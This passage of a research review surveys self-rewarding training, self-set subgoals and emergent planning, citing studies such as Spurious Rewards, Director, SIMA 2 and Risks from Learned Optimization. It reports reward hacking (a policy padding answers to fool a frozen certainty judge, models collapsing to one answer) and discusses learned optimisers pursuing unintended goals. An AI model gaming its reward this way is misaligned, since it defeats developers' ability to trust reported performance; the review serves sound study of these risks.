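| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Average for mathematics and code | 40.2 | 50.4 | 48.6 for the best earlier model of its kind, trained on human-chosen problems |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | Average for mathematics | 42.6 | 49.1 | 44.4 with problems from an untrained challenger |

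R-Zero's comparison is the most informative about learning to set problems. The method of labelling answers was the same in both cases, so training the challenger accounts for most of the 6.5-point gain. Absolute Zero was compared with models that had different starting points and training data. Its success also seems to depend a good deal on what the model could already do, since it gained only 3.2 points on Llama 3.1 8B, which had weaker initial skills, compared with 10.2 on the Qwen coding model.

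### What happens with random or wrong rewards

Some of these gains may not come from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards ranging from correct to meaningless and measured its accuracy on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
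| Chance | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The random reward is the most important control. It contains no information about answer quality, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The wrong-answer control used only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for repeating that answer. The format control shows that part of the gain came from putting the answer in the place the marking program checked. In these results, rewarding correct answers added about 8 points more than random rewards did, and 2 points more than rewards based on majority voting.

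The effect depended heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned by writing Python code, without running it, and that its answers with code were more accurate. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent, even with meaningless rewards. Training seems to have strengthened a habit the model already had.

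It is less obvious how random rewards can do this. If rewards are independent of the answers, the policy gradient is zero on average, since an update is as likely to discourage a good answer as to reinforce it. But GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, usually to 20 per cent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while one with a probability of 0.85 could rise to 1.02, so the limit never restricts its increase. The limit can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed it, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

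*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also connects random rewards with this limit. According to the paper, training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over different outputs, and uses no information from the reward. The paper therefore treats entropy as something that can stabilise training but not replace a real reward.

Another explanation is that the Qwen models had seen the test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question and asked for the rest. It completed 54.6 per cent of the questions exactly, but none from a benchmark published after the model. They then generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training with correct, random and inverted rewards (1 for incorrect solutions and 0 for correct ones). Only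 correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards can evidently help a model recover answers it has stored, but to improve steadily on new problems it needs rewards that favour correct solutions.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for the mechanism inside the network and attributed the effect to shortcuts that retrieve memorised answers. It counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This criterion is loose, because it would also include questions the model had really learned to solve. Contamination may not explain the whole effect, either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, because the datasets are absent from the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, though that list may be incomplete.

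Methods that use no outside answers should be compared with the same model trained for the same number of steps on a random reward. Improvement over the starting model is not enough, especially for a Qwen model on MATH500, because even a meaningless reward can bring out what the model learned in earlier training. The test should also include new problems and another family of models, so Intuitor's gain in programming and Absolute Zero's smaller gain on Llama are better evidence than the headline mathematics scores. Eureka is less exposed to this problem because its robot policies start from random parameters.

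### When self-training collapses

A reward based on agreement can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving 12 six times and 15 four times. Majority voting rewards 12, so training makes the model answer 12 more often and raises its reward, even if the correct answer is 15. A model that gave the same answer to every question would receive the highest possible reward.

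In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreeing with its own majority answer. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on correct answers. With longer training on a harder set of problems, its accuracy suddenly collapsed while its reward rose close to the maximum, because it had learned to give the same final answer to every problem. Stopping training early avoided the collapse, as did taking the majority answers from a fixed earlier version of the model.

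Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in *No Free Lunch* (2025), which tested several rewards based on a model's internal signals, such as its confidence. These rewards improved base models early in training, sometimes as much as rewarding checked answers did, but further training reduced performance below its starting level. Instruction-tuned models gained little at any stage. Results from the best point of a short run therefore overstate what such a reward can do, because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop.

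R-Zero showed an early sign of the same problem. As the challenger wrote harder problems, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds. The solver's test scores were still rising, but it was learning from more and more wrong answers.

Freezing the judge, as Shafayat and colleagues did with the majority answers, can make the reward easier to exploit. Intuitor's developers found that when a frozen copy of the original model measured certainty, the policy learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. The frozen copy was very certain about this extra text, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen in their runs when the current model measured its own certainty.

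The two results are compatible. The majority answers were frozen before training began, so nothing the policy wrote could change what counted as correct. The certainty judge was also frozen, but it had to score new text at every step, which gave the policy a fixed target to exploit. A reward is protected if the policy can't raise it without doing the task. Freezing helps if it removes that possibility, and a changing judge helps only if it happens to change in the right direction. Checked answers and well-made unit tests are safer because they depend on something outside the policy, although a model that works out how a test scores it can still cheat.

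### Which rewards change as the model learns

The methods look alike in that a language model supplies the score, but they differ in what learning changes.

| Source of the reward | What changes while the policy learns | What remains fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests and checked answers | Nothing | The program and the correct answers |
| Eureka and R²E | Nothing in a training run; the code changes between runs | The fitness function |
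| Rubrics with a separate judge | Nothing | The rubrics and the judge |
| Kimi K2's judge | The judge's parameters | The written rubrics and the checked tasks |
| Self-rewarding models | The judge, once per round | The grading prompt |
| Intuitor | The reward for a given text, at every update | The formula for certainty |
| Absolute Zero | The problems, and what the proposer earns for each | The interpreter and both reward formulas |
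| R-Zero | The problems and the answers that count as correct | The voting rule and the challenger's formula |

A separate judge model with fixed rubrics only replaces a human grader. Somebody still chooses the standard before training, and the policy has no effect on it. Eureka searches for a reward function, but each robot learns from a finished one. Absolute Zero is a borderline case because the model influences which tasks it gets but not the criterion for success, since its solver must always give the answer that the interpreter accepts.

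Self-rewarding models, Intuitor, R-Zero and Kimi K2's judge are closer to a system that learns its own reward function. In each, training changes the score that a given answer would receive. The first three also lack a reliable outside check on their rewards. LIRPG and the Capture the Flag agents had one, since they adjusted their rewards to increase a task reward that somebody had defined. In R-Zero, nothing in training corrects the majority answer when it is wrong. Kimi K2's judge has an outside check on mathematics and code, and its developers rely on the judging skill learned there carrying over to tasks that no program can check.

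None of the four has to plan towards its reward, since the finished model can answer without computing its certainty or taking a vote. The evidence for a performance gain is also strongest where the reward is tied to an external check, such as a fitness function, an interpreter or a reference answer. Developers who have a good check can use it directly, so the case for a changing reward is strongest for open-ended work, where checks are weakest and gains are hardest to measure.

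## Agents that set their own tasks and subgoals

Absolute Zero and R-Zero trained models on single-answer practice problems that the models wrote themselves. An agent that acts in a world for thousands of steps can also choose its own goals, such as reaching a doorway or building a campfire, and then learn or plan how to achieve them. These goals may replace the task reward or help the agent earn it.

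### Serving an objective or replacing it

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from the next room and first heads for the door. Reaching the door is a subgoal that serves an objective somebody else set. If the cup turns out to be on a nearby table, a well-designed robot drops that subgoal because it no longer helps. Now suppose the robot spends the night in a workshop with no assignment, and decides to stack some boxes and then open a drawer. Stacking boxes can't be judged a mistake in the same way, because there is no outside task for it to serve. The robot is pursuing goals it picked itself instead of an outside objective, although its designers still decided how it picks them.

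Researchers call an agent autotelic (from the Greek words for "self" and "end") if it invents goals and learns to reach them. The case for building such agents comes from open-ended learning, which aims for systems that never stop acquiring new skills. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning long avoided the questions of which task an agent should pursue and how to measure its progress, since people had usually answered both before training began. These questions are unavoidable in worlds with no clear reward, such as the game Minecraft. An agent that has mastered a list of tasks written by people also learns nothing more from it, but could continue to improve if it kept inventing tasks at the edge of its ability.

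This argument shows that an open-ended learner needs a steady supply of tasks, but not that the agent must supply them itself, since users or another model could do so. It also doesn't show that the new skills will be useful, because an agent could keep inventing new patterns of boxes to stack.

### Goals chosen in a learned world model

In many designs the self-set goals serve a task reward. In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) introduced Director, an agent with a manager policy that picks a goal every eight steps and a worker policy that chooses actions to reach it. Each goal is a state of a learned world model, which compresses the agent's observations into 1,024 numbers and predicts how they will change after each action.

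Choosing 1,024 numbers directly would be difficult for the manager, so another network, the goal autoencoder, learns to compress each state into eight symbols, each with eight possible values, and to expand the symbols back into a full state. The manager then chooses from about 17 million possible codes and can learn about each symbol separately.

The two policies have different rewards. The manager earns the task reward plus a small exploration bonus, which is the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the states that the agent reaches. The error is large for unfamiliar states. The worker, in the standard version, earns nothing for the task. Its reward depends only on how similar the state s that it reaches is to the goal g:

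r = (g · s) / m²

Here g · s is the dot product of the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, and m is the length of the longer vector. The reward is 1 if s and g are identical, 0.5 if they point in the same direction but one is twice as long, and 0 if they are at right angles.

Hafner and colleagues wrote this formula by hand, but learning determines all its inputs. The manager picks g, and the world model, which changes during training, determines which situations count as similar. The worker's reward therefore comes largely from another part of the system. The designers still fix the final objective through the task reward, and training discourages the manager from choosing goals that don't help earn that reward or find new states.

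Hafner and colleagues tested Director on tasks with very rare rewards. In one set, a four-legged robot had to find an object in a maze using its body sensors and a first-person camera. It controlled its joints 50 times a second for a minute, and earned a reward only while it touched the object. In the other set, the agent moved a square over coloured pads and earned a reward only after activating all of them in the right order. Neither comparison agent has a manager. DreamerV2 learns in a world model, as Director does, and Plan2Explore adds an exploration bonus. The table summarises five runs of each agent.

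| Task | DreamerV2 | Plan2Explore | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest maze | Succeeds | Makes some progress | Succeeds |
| Three larger mazes | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Three pads | Sometimes finds the order | Does much better than DreamerV2 | Succeeds |
| Four pads | Fails | Earns some reward | Succeeds |
| Five pads | Fails | Struggles | Succeeds |
| Six pads | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

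Director needed the manager's exploration bonus as well as subgoals to succeed in the mazes. When Hafner and colleagues removed the bonus, Director no longer learned the maze they used for this test. Giving the worker a bonus as well made the results worse, because the robot's legs moved too chaotically. Plan2Explore had a similar problem and often flipped the robot over. Director could explore by trying a new destination while the worker kept the robot walking steadily. The manager also had only 375 decisions to learn from in each attempt, compared with the worker's 3,000.

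The world model can turn a goal back into an image, so people can see what goal the manager has set. In the video game Pong, the manager's goals showed a higher number on the score display, and the worker reached them by outplaying the opponent. In the survival game Crafter, the goals showed more wood and stone in the inventory. If a worker could change the display without winning points, such a goal would reward it for doing so. Hafner and colleagues acknowledged that reward hacking was still possible and suggested that an overseer could monitor the images.

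Both of Director's policies learn from imagined sequences of 16 steps, enough for two goals. Despite the paper's title, after this training the manager outputs each goal directly, and Director acts without comparing possible futures. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that Director's world model predicts only one step at a time. To predict where the robot will be after pursuing a goal, Director must therefore imagine every step on the way.

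### Subtasks that keep the original reward

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent a model of each skill, so that it could plan in larger steps. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. In this work a skill, which researchers call an option, consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop. Its model predicts how much reward the agent will collect while using the skill and where it will end up. The planner can then treat the skill as one long action:

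V(s) ← max over o of [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′)]

Here o can be an ordinary action or a skill, r(s, o) is the predicted reward while o is carried out, and p(s′ | s, o) is the probability of ending in state s′, discounted for the time it takes. If the agent has a skill for walking to the door, a single update can cover the whole walk across a room.

To learn a skill, the agent needs a subtask to practise. Many earlier methods set subtasks such as "reach the doorway by the shortest path" and ignored the task reward on the way. Sutton and colleagues instead keep the task reward and add a bonus that depends on where the skill stops. If the subtask is to attain a certain feature of the state, stopping in state s is worth

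z(s) = v(s) + (w̄ − w) x(s)

where v(s) is the state's estimated value for the main task and x(s) is the strength of the feature. The value estimate currently gives the feature a weight of w, and w̄ is one of the highest weights it has had. The agent thus prepares for occasions when the feature will matter more than it does now. A cook could practise reaching the fire extinguisher in this way, although it has little value on most days.

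They first tested the idea in a gridworld with two rooms connected by a doorway. Reaching the goal in the second room gave a reward of 1, and each step in part of the first room incurred a penalty of 1. The size of the bonus affects the skill. Suppose the direct route to the doorway takes 7 steps, two of them penalized, and a penalty-free detour takes 11. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 is worth 0.932 after 7 steps and 0.895 after 11. The direct route gains 0.037 in bonus but loses about 2 in penalties, so the agent takes the detour. With a bonus of 100, the direct route gains 3.7, so the agent takes it instead.

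The experiment showed the same pattern. The learned skill avoided the penalties when the bonus w̄ was 1, took the shortest path through them when it was 100, and behaved in between when it was 10. The size of this one bonus can therefore determine whether an agent pursues a subgoal at the expense of the main task.

Planning was much faster with the skill that avoided the penalties than with single moves alone. The shortest-path skill slowed planning down because each update had to consider an extra option that was seldom useful. In a larger gridworld with four rooms, where a third of moves went in the wrong direction, planning was again fastest with skills learned from reward-respecting subtasks. Shortest-path skills came second, ahead of skills from two other published methods. These comparisons counted the planner's look-ahead operations but not the experience needed to learn the skills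 and their models, so the saving is worthwhile mainly for an agent that runs long enough to reuse its skills.

### What the experiments show about OaK

In 2025, Sutton proposed OaK (Options and Knowledge), a design for a complete agent that forms subproblems, learns skills to solve them and plans with models of those skills. The paper on reward-respecting subtasks had already outlined this architecture as an extension of its method. The table compares the paper's experiments with the full design it described.

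| Part of the design | What the gridworld experiments demonstrated | What remained a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Features | None; the researchers supplied one for each square | The agent constructs its own features and judges them by how useful they are |
| Subtasks | Doorways chosen by the researchers led to useful skills | The agent decides which features to turn into subtasks |
| Skills and models | The agent learned both from random movement | Learning with richer features or neural networks |
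| Planning | Skills helped the agent find good values for the main task | The agent chooses which states to plan from, and plans to improve its subtasks and models |
| The whole cycle | Each stage worked in turn | All stages run at once, and results from planning guide the earlier stages |

In the experiments, the agent learned to solve subproblems that people had chosen. The experiments did not test the part of OaK in which an agent would set its own goals by forming good subproblems without help. The final objective would still come from outside, since every reward-respecting subtask includes the reward for the main task.

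### Subgoals without a reward for reaching them

An agent can also pursue subgoals without any reward for reaching them. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, found such subgoals inside a sequence model, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Their method has three stages:

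1. A sequence model learns to predict the actions of expert agents that visit coloured places in a certain order. The recordings contain no rewards and no labels that show where an expert is heading.
2. The researchers freeze this model and train a second network, the metacontroller, to steer it by changing its internal activations. During this stage, the metacontroller can see the whole recording, including what happens later.
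3. A new policy, which sees only the past, takes over the choice of how to steer. It learns by reinforcement learning from the task reward.

At each step, the metacontroller combines a newly proposed steering code z̃ with the previous code:

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

The old code stays in use when β is near 0, and the new one replaces it when β is near 1. Kobayashi and colleagues did not specify when the metacontroller should switch, yet it learned to keep β near 0 and make it jump towards 1 almost exactly when an expert changed its destination. Each code made the sequence model carry out a whole stretch of behaviour, such as walking to the blue place.

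The final tests, in a gridworld and with a simulated four-legged robot, used longer tasks that put the places in new orders. The agent earned a single reward, only for completing the entire sequence. To see how much choosing destinations instead of individual moves could help, suppose a task requires visiting three destinations in the right order, chosen from four, and each is ten moves away, with four possible moves at each step. An agent that picks destinations at random succeeds on average once in 4³, or 64, attempts. An agent that picks moves at random follows one particular correct route on average only once in 4³⁰ attempts, or about a billion billion.

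Sampling from the pretrained sequence model worked much better than making random moves, but it still completed a task only about once in a million attempts. Success was so rare that training the model directly with GRPO failed. Reinforcement learning over the steering codes reached a high success rate. CompILE, an earlier method for finding skills in recordings, did not learn within a million episodes.

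Two ablations help explain the result. When the metacontroller had to change its code at every step, the agent started with a fairly high success rate but failed to improve, probably because it had too many choices to learn about from a single reward. When the sequence model was trained together with the metacontroller instead of staying frozen, the system usually switched codes only once, at the start, and later reinforcement learning had almost no success.

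Unlike Director's worker, the frozen model gets no reward for reaching a subgoal. It learned to reach subgoals by imitating the experts, so the task reward only has to train the new policy to choose among them. The subgoals serve an objective that the experimenters fixed. This is good evidence that hierarchical behaviour does not require a learned reward function. However, the researchers built the test tasks from the same kinds of subgoals that the experts had pursued, so the experiment does not show that the agent could invent a useful subgoal missing from the recordings. Kobayashi and colleagues urged caution because the setting was controlled, and suggested reasoning in large language models as a next test.

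### Practice on tasks invented by a model

SIMA 2 comes closer to replacing an outside objective, at least while it practises. It plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and controlling a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model, and trained it first on recordings of human play, then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. In the games used for training, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to human players. It had not yet practised on goals it set itself.

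The team added two more Gemini models so that the agent could learn new games without human demonstrations. The task setter uses the current situation to propose an instruction that should be achievable. The reward model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, using a written rubric for whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything unnecessary. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The team adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of recordings. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts.

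Researchers tested the method in ASKA, a Viking village-building game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. To measure the effect of scored practice separately, they first used a fixed set of tasks written by people, such as "Gather the berries". Over several rounds of training, performance across the whole set rose above 50, and on some tasks it exceeded the scores of human recordings. The baseline was the same agent before practice, so the gain came from the added training, not a different network.

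As with the self-rewarding language models, some of this gain may reflect the judge's preferences, and human ratings would be a stronger test. Using a fixed set also makes it unclear how much the task setter contributes. One could measure this by giving two copies of the agent equal practice, one on invented tasks and the other on human tasks, and testing both on a third set. The SIMA Team reported that the agent could also improve with the full system, including in photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3.

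During practice, the invented tasks replace whatever the game's makers would count as success, and the agent gets no reward for a thriving village unless that is part of its instructions. A separate model chooses the tasks for the agent. The developers write that model's prompt, and they can also give it the agent's test results so that it sets more tasks for weak skills. The practice teaches the agent to follow instructions in a new game, as the developers want. The system as a whole is therefore autotelic in a limited sense, though the agent inside it still follows instructions.

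### Goals that test a world model

An agent may also pursue a goal to test its world model. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) describes a game-playing agent that chooses goals both to test its model and to win. The agent starts without knowing the game's rules and keeps 20 candidate rule sets, each written as a short program. Each goal is to cause a collision, either by touching an object itself or by pushing or shooting one object into another.

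Each goal has an exploitation value, which is higher if the most probable rules predict that the collision will earn points or help to win. It also has an exploration value, which is higher the more the 20 candidates' predictions of the outcome differ. If ten candidates predict that yellow squares are deadly and ten predict that they are harmless, touching one would be very informative. The agent would learn nothing from walking into a wall if all 20 predict that the wall will stop it. The agent samples goals in proportion to their combined value and searches for a ten-step plan to reach the chosen one. It also simulates a few steps ahead to avoid actions that it expects to be fatal.

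This agent does plan, and it has to learn what counts as winning, but it does not create its own objective. The game has a fixed rule for winning, and the agent can correct its beliefs about that rule through experience. Touching an object it is uncertain about is useful only because knowing the game better helps the agent win.

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, designed a system that sets goals specifically to improve its world model. One part, the Curator, proposes a change to the model, such as a new rule, and then writes two kinds of test goals. Some should become achievable if the change is right. Others were already achievable and check that the change does no harm. The Curator plans how to reach each goal, and another part, the Actor, carries out the plans and reports the results. When the system cannot list all possible changes and goals, it estimates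 the usefulness of a change with this score:

score = q Σ [p(g with the change) − p(g without it)] − λc

Here q is the estimated probability that the change is valid, p is the success rate on test goal g, c is the penalty for a larger model, and λ is the weight on that penalty. The sum covers goals that are currently out of reach but might become achievable. Suppose the Curator proposes the rule that a key opens a door, with q at 0.9 and λc at 0.2. If the rule raises success from 0 to 0.8 on one goal and from 0.1 to 0.6 on another, its score is 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.5) − 0.2 = 0.97, and the Curator keeps it if the successes are reliable. A rule about the colour of the door might be equally true, but if it doesn't raise success on any goal, its score is −0.2 and the Curator leaves it out.

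Dai and colleagues first tested their criterion against human behaviour by asking 70 people to work out causal rules in a simulated alchemy task, in which finer observations were noisier. People chose a medium level of detail in 43 per cent of their decisions, and the criterion predicted these choices better than measures based on gaining information. This result supports the criterion as an account of human choices but does not show that it improves an artificial agent. In simulations, using the criterion to choose what to represent contributed more to transfer between tasks than the choice of exploration method did. In a third experiment, a language model proposed the rules. This system built smaller collections of rules that transferred better than the baselines, which included PPO and a program-writing agent called WorldCoder, but the advantage disappeared when the criterion was removed.

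The test goals serve the world model, which helps with goals that come from each environment. The designers also fixed the scoring rule, which favours changes that let the agent do more, whether or not anybody wants those new things done. Without outside tasks to limit which goals count, such a system would collect abilities for their own sake.

### When a flat agent or a prompt does as well

A "flat" agent has no separate levels for choosing goals and reaching them. In several of these studies, flat agents did as well as those with separate levels once rewards were frequent or there was enough time to plan. Hafner and colleagues also tested Director on standard benchmarks, including 55 Atari games and 20 simulated control tasks. When the worker learned only from the manager's goals, Director solved many of these tasks but did somewhat worse overall than DreamerV2. When the worker also received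 the task reward, Director matched DreamerV2 overall and had a higher median score on the Atari games, though its computation took about 20 per cent longer. For tasks like these, developers would gain little from adding a manager.

In Sutton and colleagues' four-room gridworld, planning with single moves was slow at first but eventually did slightly better than every method that used skills. The researchers cautioned that the difference might not be meaningful because it came from estimated values. Either way, the skills sped up planning but did not improve the final result. As with the learned rewards for planners, more computing power could replace the skills in a small world but perhaps not in a large one.

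Language models offer another alternative, because they have already learned from text how people break down many tasks. In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) introduced TheoryCoder-2, which uses a language model to write reusable abstract actions, such as "move to", and then plans with them. Every system they tested solved three simple kinds of puzzle. A language model that was given the puzzle and wrote out the moves processed the least text, and TheoryCoder-2 processed the second least. On harder tasks, they reported that TheoryCoder-2 succeeded where the other systems failed. The strongest model they prompted directly was o4-mini, from 2025, so a newer model may solve more of these tasks without learned abstractions.

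A prompted model can also act as the manager for a trained agent. The SIMA Team had the larger Gemini Pro watch the game and periodically send SIMA 2 a new instruction. Given a diagram of how to build a campfire, Gemini Pro broke the job into steps, and SIMA 2 carried them out. This was a single demonstration without a success rate, but the manager needed no training and no reward for choosing good subgoals. Prompting was far less effective for choosing the actions themselves. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Pro succeeded on only 7 per cent of the automatically checked tasks, and Gemini Flash-Lite on 3.2 per cent.

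Developers of advanced agents may therefore get many subgoals from a pretrained model and use reinforcement learning mainly to teach the agent to carry them out. The agent would then set and pursue intermediate goals without learning a separate reward function for choosing them. Learning subgoals is more likely to be worth the effort where text is a poor guide, as in controlling a robot's joints or working in an environment people have never described. The Director and Kobayashi experiments support this for simulated robots, but neither compared its learned manager with a language model given the same observations and a worker able to follow its instructions.

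## Goals and planning that arise in training without being designed

Director's manager sets goals because its developers built it to. A network without a manager might still learn to represent a goal and plan towards it, because planning is a good way to earn a fixed reward. Developers could then keep the reward function fixed and still not know what goal the system is pursuing.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, defined what a network needs in order to plan towards goals. It must represent outcomes that its behaviour could influence, predict which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently use these predictions to bring about some favoured set of outcomes, which are its goals. A planner with separate world and reward models could meet this definition, but so could a single network that learned all of this implicitly. Ngo and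 colleagues called it an open question how far existing networks meet it. Most experiments test only the planning or only the goal.

### The argument for learned search

The best-known argument that training will produce such systems comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for good network parameters. If the network it finds also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Their argument has four premises:

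1. Some environments are so varied that training cannot prepare a separate response for every situation.
2. A network that searches while it runs can find a good response to a situation it has never met.
3. Training tends to find networks that perform well and are simple, and a search procedure is a compact substitute for a long list of responses.
4. Training selects networks by their outputs, and many different internal objectives lead to the same outputs in training.

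If all four hold, an advanced system may search for plans that serve an objective nobody chose. To illustrate the first two premises, Hubinger and colleagues used a toy model in which training divides its effort between preparing responses and building a network that can search. The total optimisation available in each situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total training effort, N is the number of situations that each need a different policy, x is how much the network searches in each situation, and f(x) is the effort needed to build a network that can search that much. P, x and f(x) are measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration.

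Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a network that contributes 10 bits of search in each situation uses 500 of them. With ten situations, each gets 100 bits without search and 50 + 10 = 60 with it. With 1,000 situations, each gets 1 bit without search and 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 with it. Search becomes worthwhile above 50 situations.

For the fourth premise, they imagined an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward until the agent meets a blue door. The wrong objective may even have an advantage because it can save computation. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child who stubbed a toe would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes far more computation than simply disliking pain.

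### Why training may not produce search

Hubinger and colleagues also gave reasons to doubt the third premise. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, but a search algorithm may not help until most of it is in place. Training could therefore fail to find a network that searches, even if that network would perform very well. Search also takes time whenever the network runs, so pressure for quick answers favours rules of thumb learned during training. And if developers build in a search procedure, as they did for the best chess and Go programs, learning another one would improve the network's performance less.

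The toy model also assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy. Real tasks overlap, and a good rule of thumb can work in thousands of situations, which lowers the effective value of N. The model's conclusion is therefore less certain when an environment is varied but its tasks have much in common.

Some of these objections are weaker for language models that write out long chains of thought. They spend more computation on each answer and can return to intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of memory to make learned search more likely. But a model can write out a plan because it learned to imitate people who plan, so the written reasoning alone doesn't show what the network computes. Researchers can investigate this more directly by looking inside the network.

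### Plans inside a Sokoban network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network, called DRC, has a memory and performs three rounds of computation before every move, but it has no separate world model or search procedure. Earlier work had found that it plays better with extra time to compute, which suggested planning but could also have resulted from complicated rules of thumb.

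Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read two predictions about each square from the network's memory. One was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, if it ever did. The other was the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Probes given only the board did far worse, so the network must have computed most of this information.

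When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended several routes at a time, some forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets. In some examples it began with a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the extra computation improved the arrows' predictions of its later moves.

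A network could hold such predictions without using them, so Bush and colleagues also altered them. They built levels in which either the agent or a box could take a short or a long route, and the agent normally chose the short one. They added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to the network's memory for every square on the short route. They also added the pattern for the first move along the long route at the start of that route. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent over 200 levels of each type, with random patterns of similar size as a control.

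| Layer altered | Agent's route, learned patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, learned patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns' results varied widely between sets, but the learned patterns had a higher average in every comparison. The researchers marked only the first move of the long route, and the network worked out the rest. This is hard to explain if the arrows were only a by-product of decisions made elsewhere in the network. The arrows also became readable at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra time.

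This is strong evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce planning, at least in one favourable case. The case is favourable because Sokoban requires planning ahead and DRC's memory has the same grid layout as the board, which makes it easy to store a plan square by square. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they did not settle whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

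The study by Bush and colleagues provides less evidence about goals than about planning. The network's plans lead to targets that are visible on the board, as the designers intended. The researchers saw the network revise some of its plans and inferred that it evaluates them. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser requires an internal objective that scores the plans, and the researchers did not identify one.

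### What a general agent has to know

A planner needs to predict the effects of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can reach a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned to do this, whatever its design. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
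- The effects of actions have fixed probabilities, and the agent observes the whole state.
- The agent receives a goal as an input. The goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

Under these conditions, an outsider who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

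√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If a transition has a probability of one half, an optimal agent that handles sequences of 101 subgoals gives an estimate of that probability with an error of at most 0.07. For an agent that succeeds only half as often, the limit is 0.10. A long enough sequence of subgoals therefore reveals an accurate model even if the agent often fails.

The proof uses choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with an unknown probability. The agent must aim for the gate to open either at most k times in 100 pulls or more than k times, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" as k rises past 70, its behaviour implies that the gate opens about 70 per cent of the time.

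The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even if these probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. They also tested a version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

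However, as Richens and colleagues pointed out, an agent that contains a world model may not use it to plan. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without planning. The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given, so it can't be used to predict which goals training produces. It supports the narrower conclusion that a general agent has the knowledge it would need to plan towards an unintended goal.

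### Agents that learned the wrong goal

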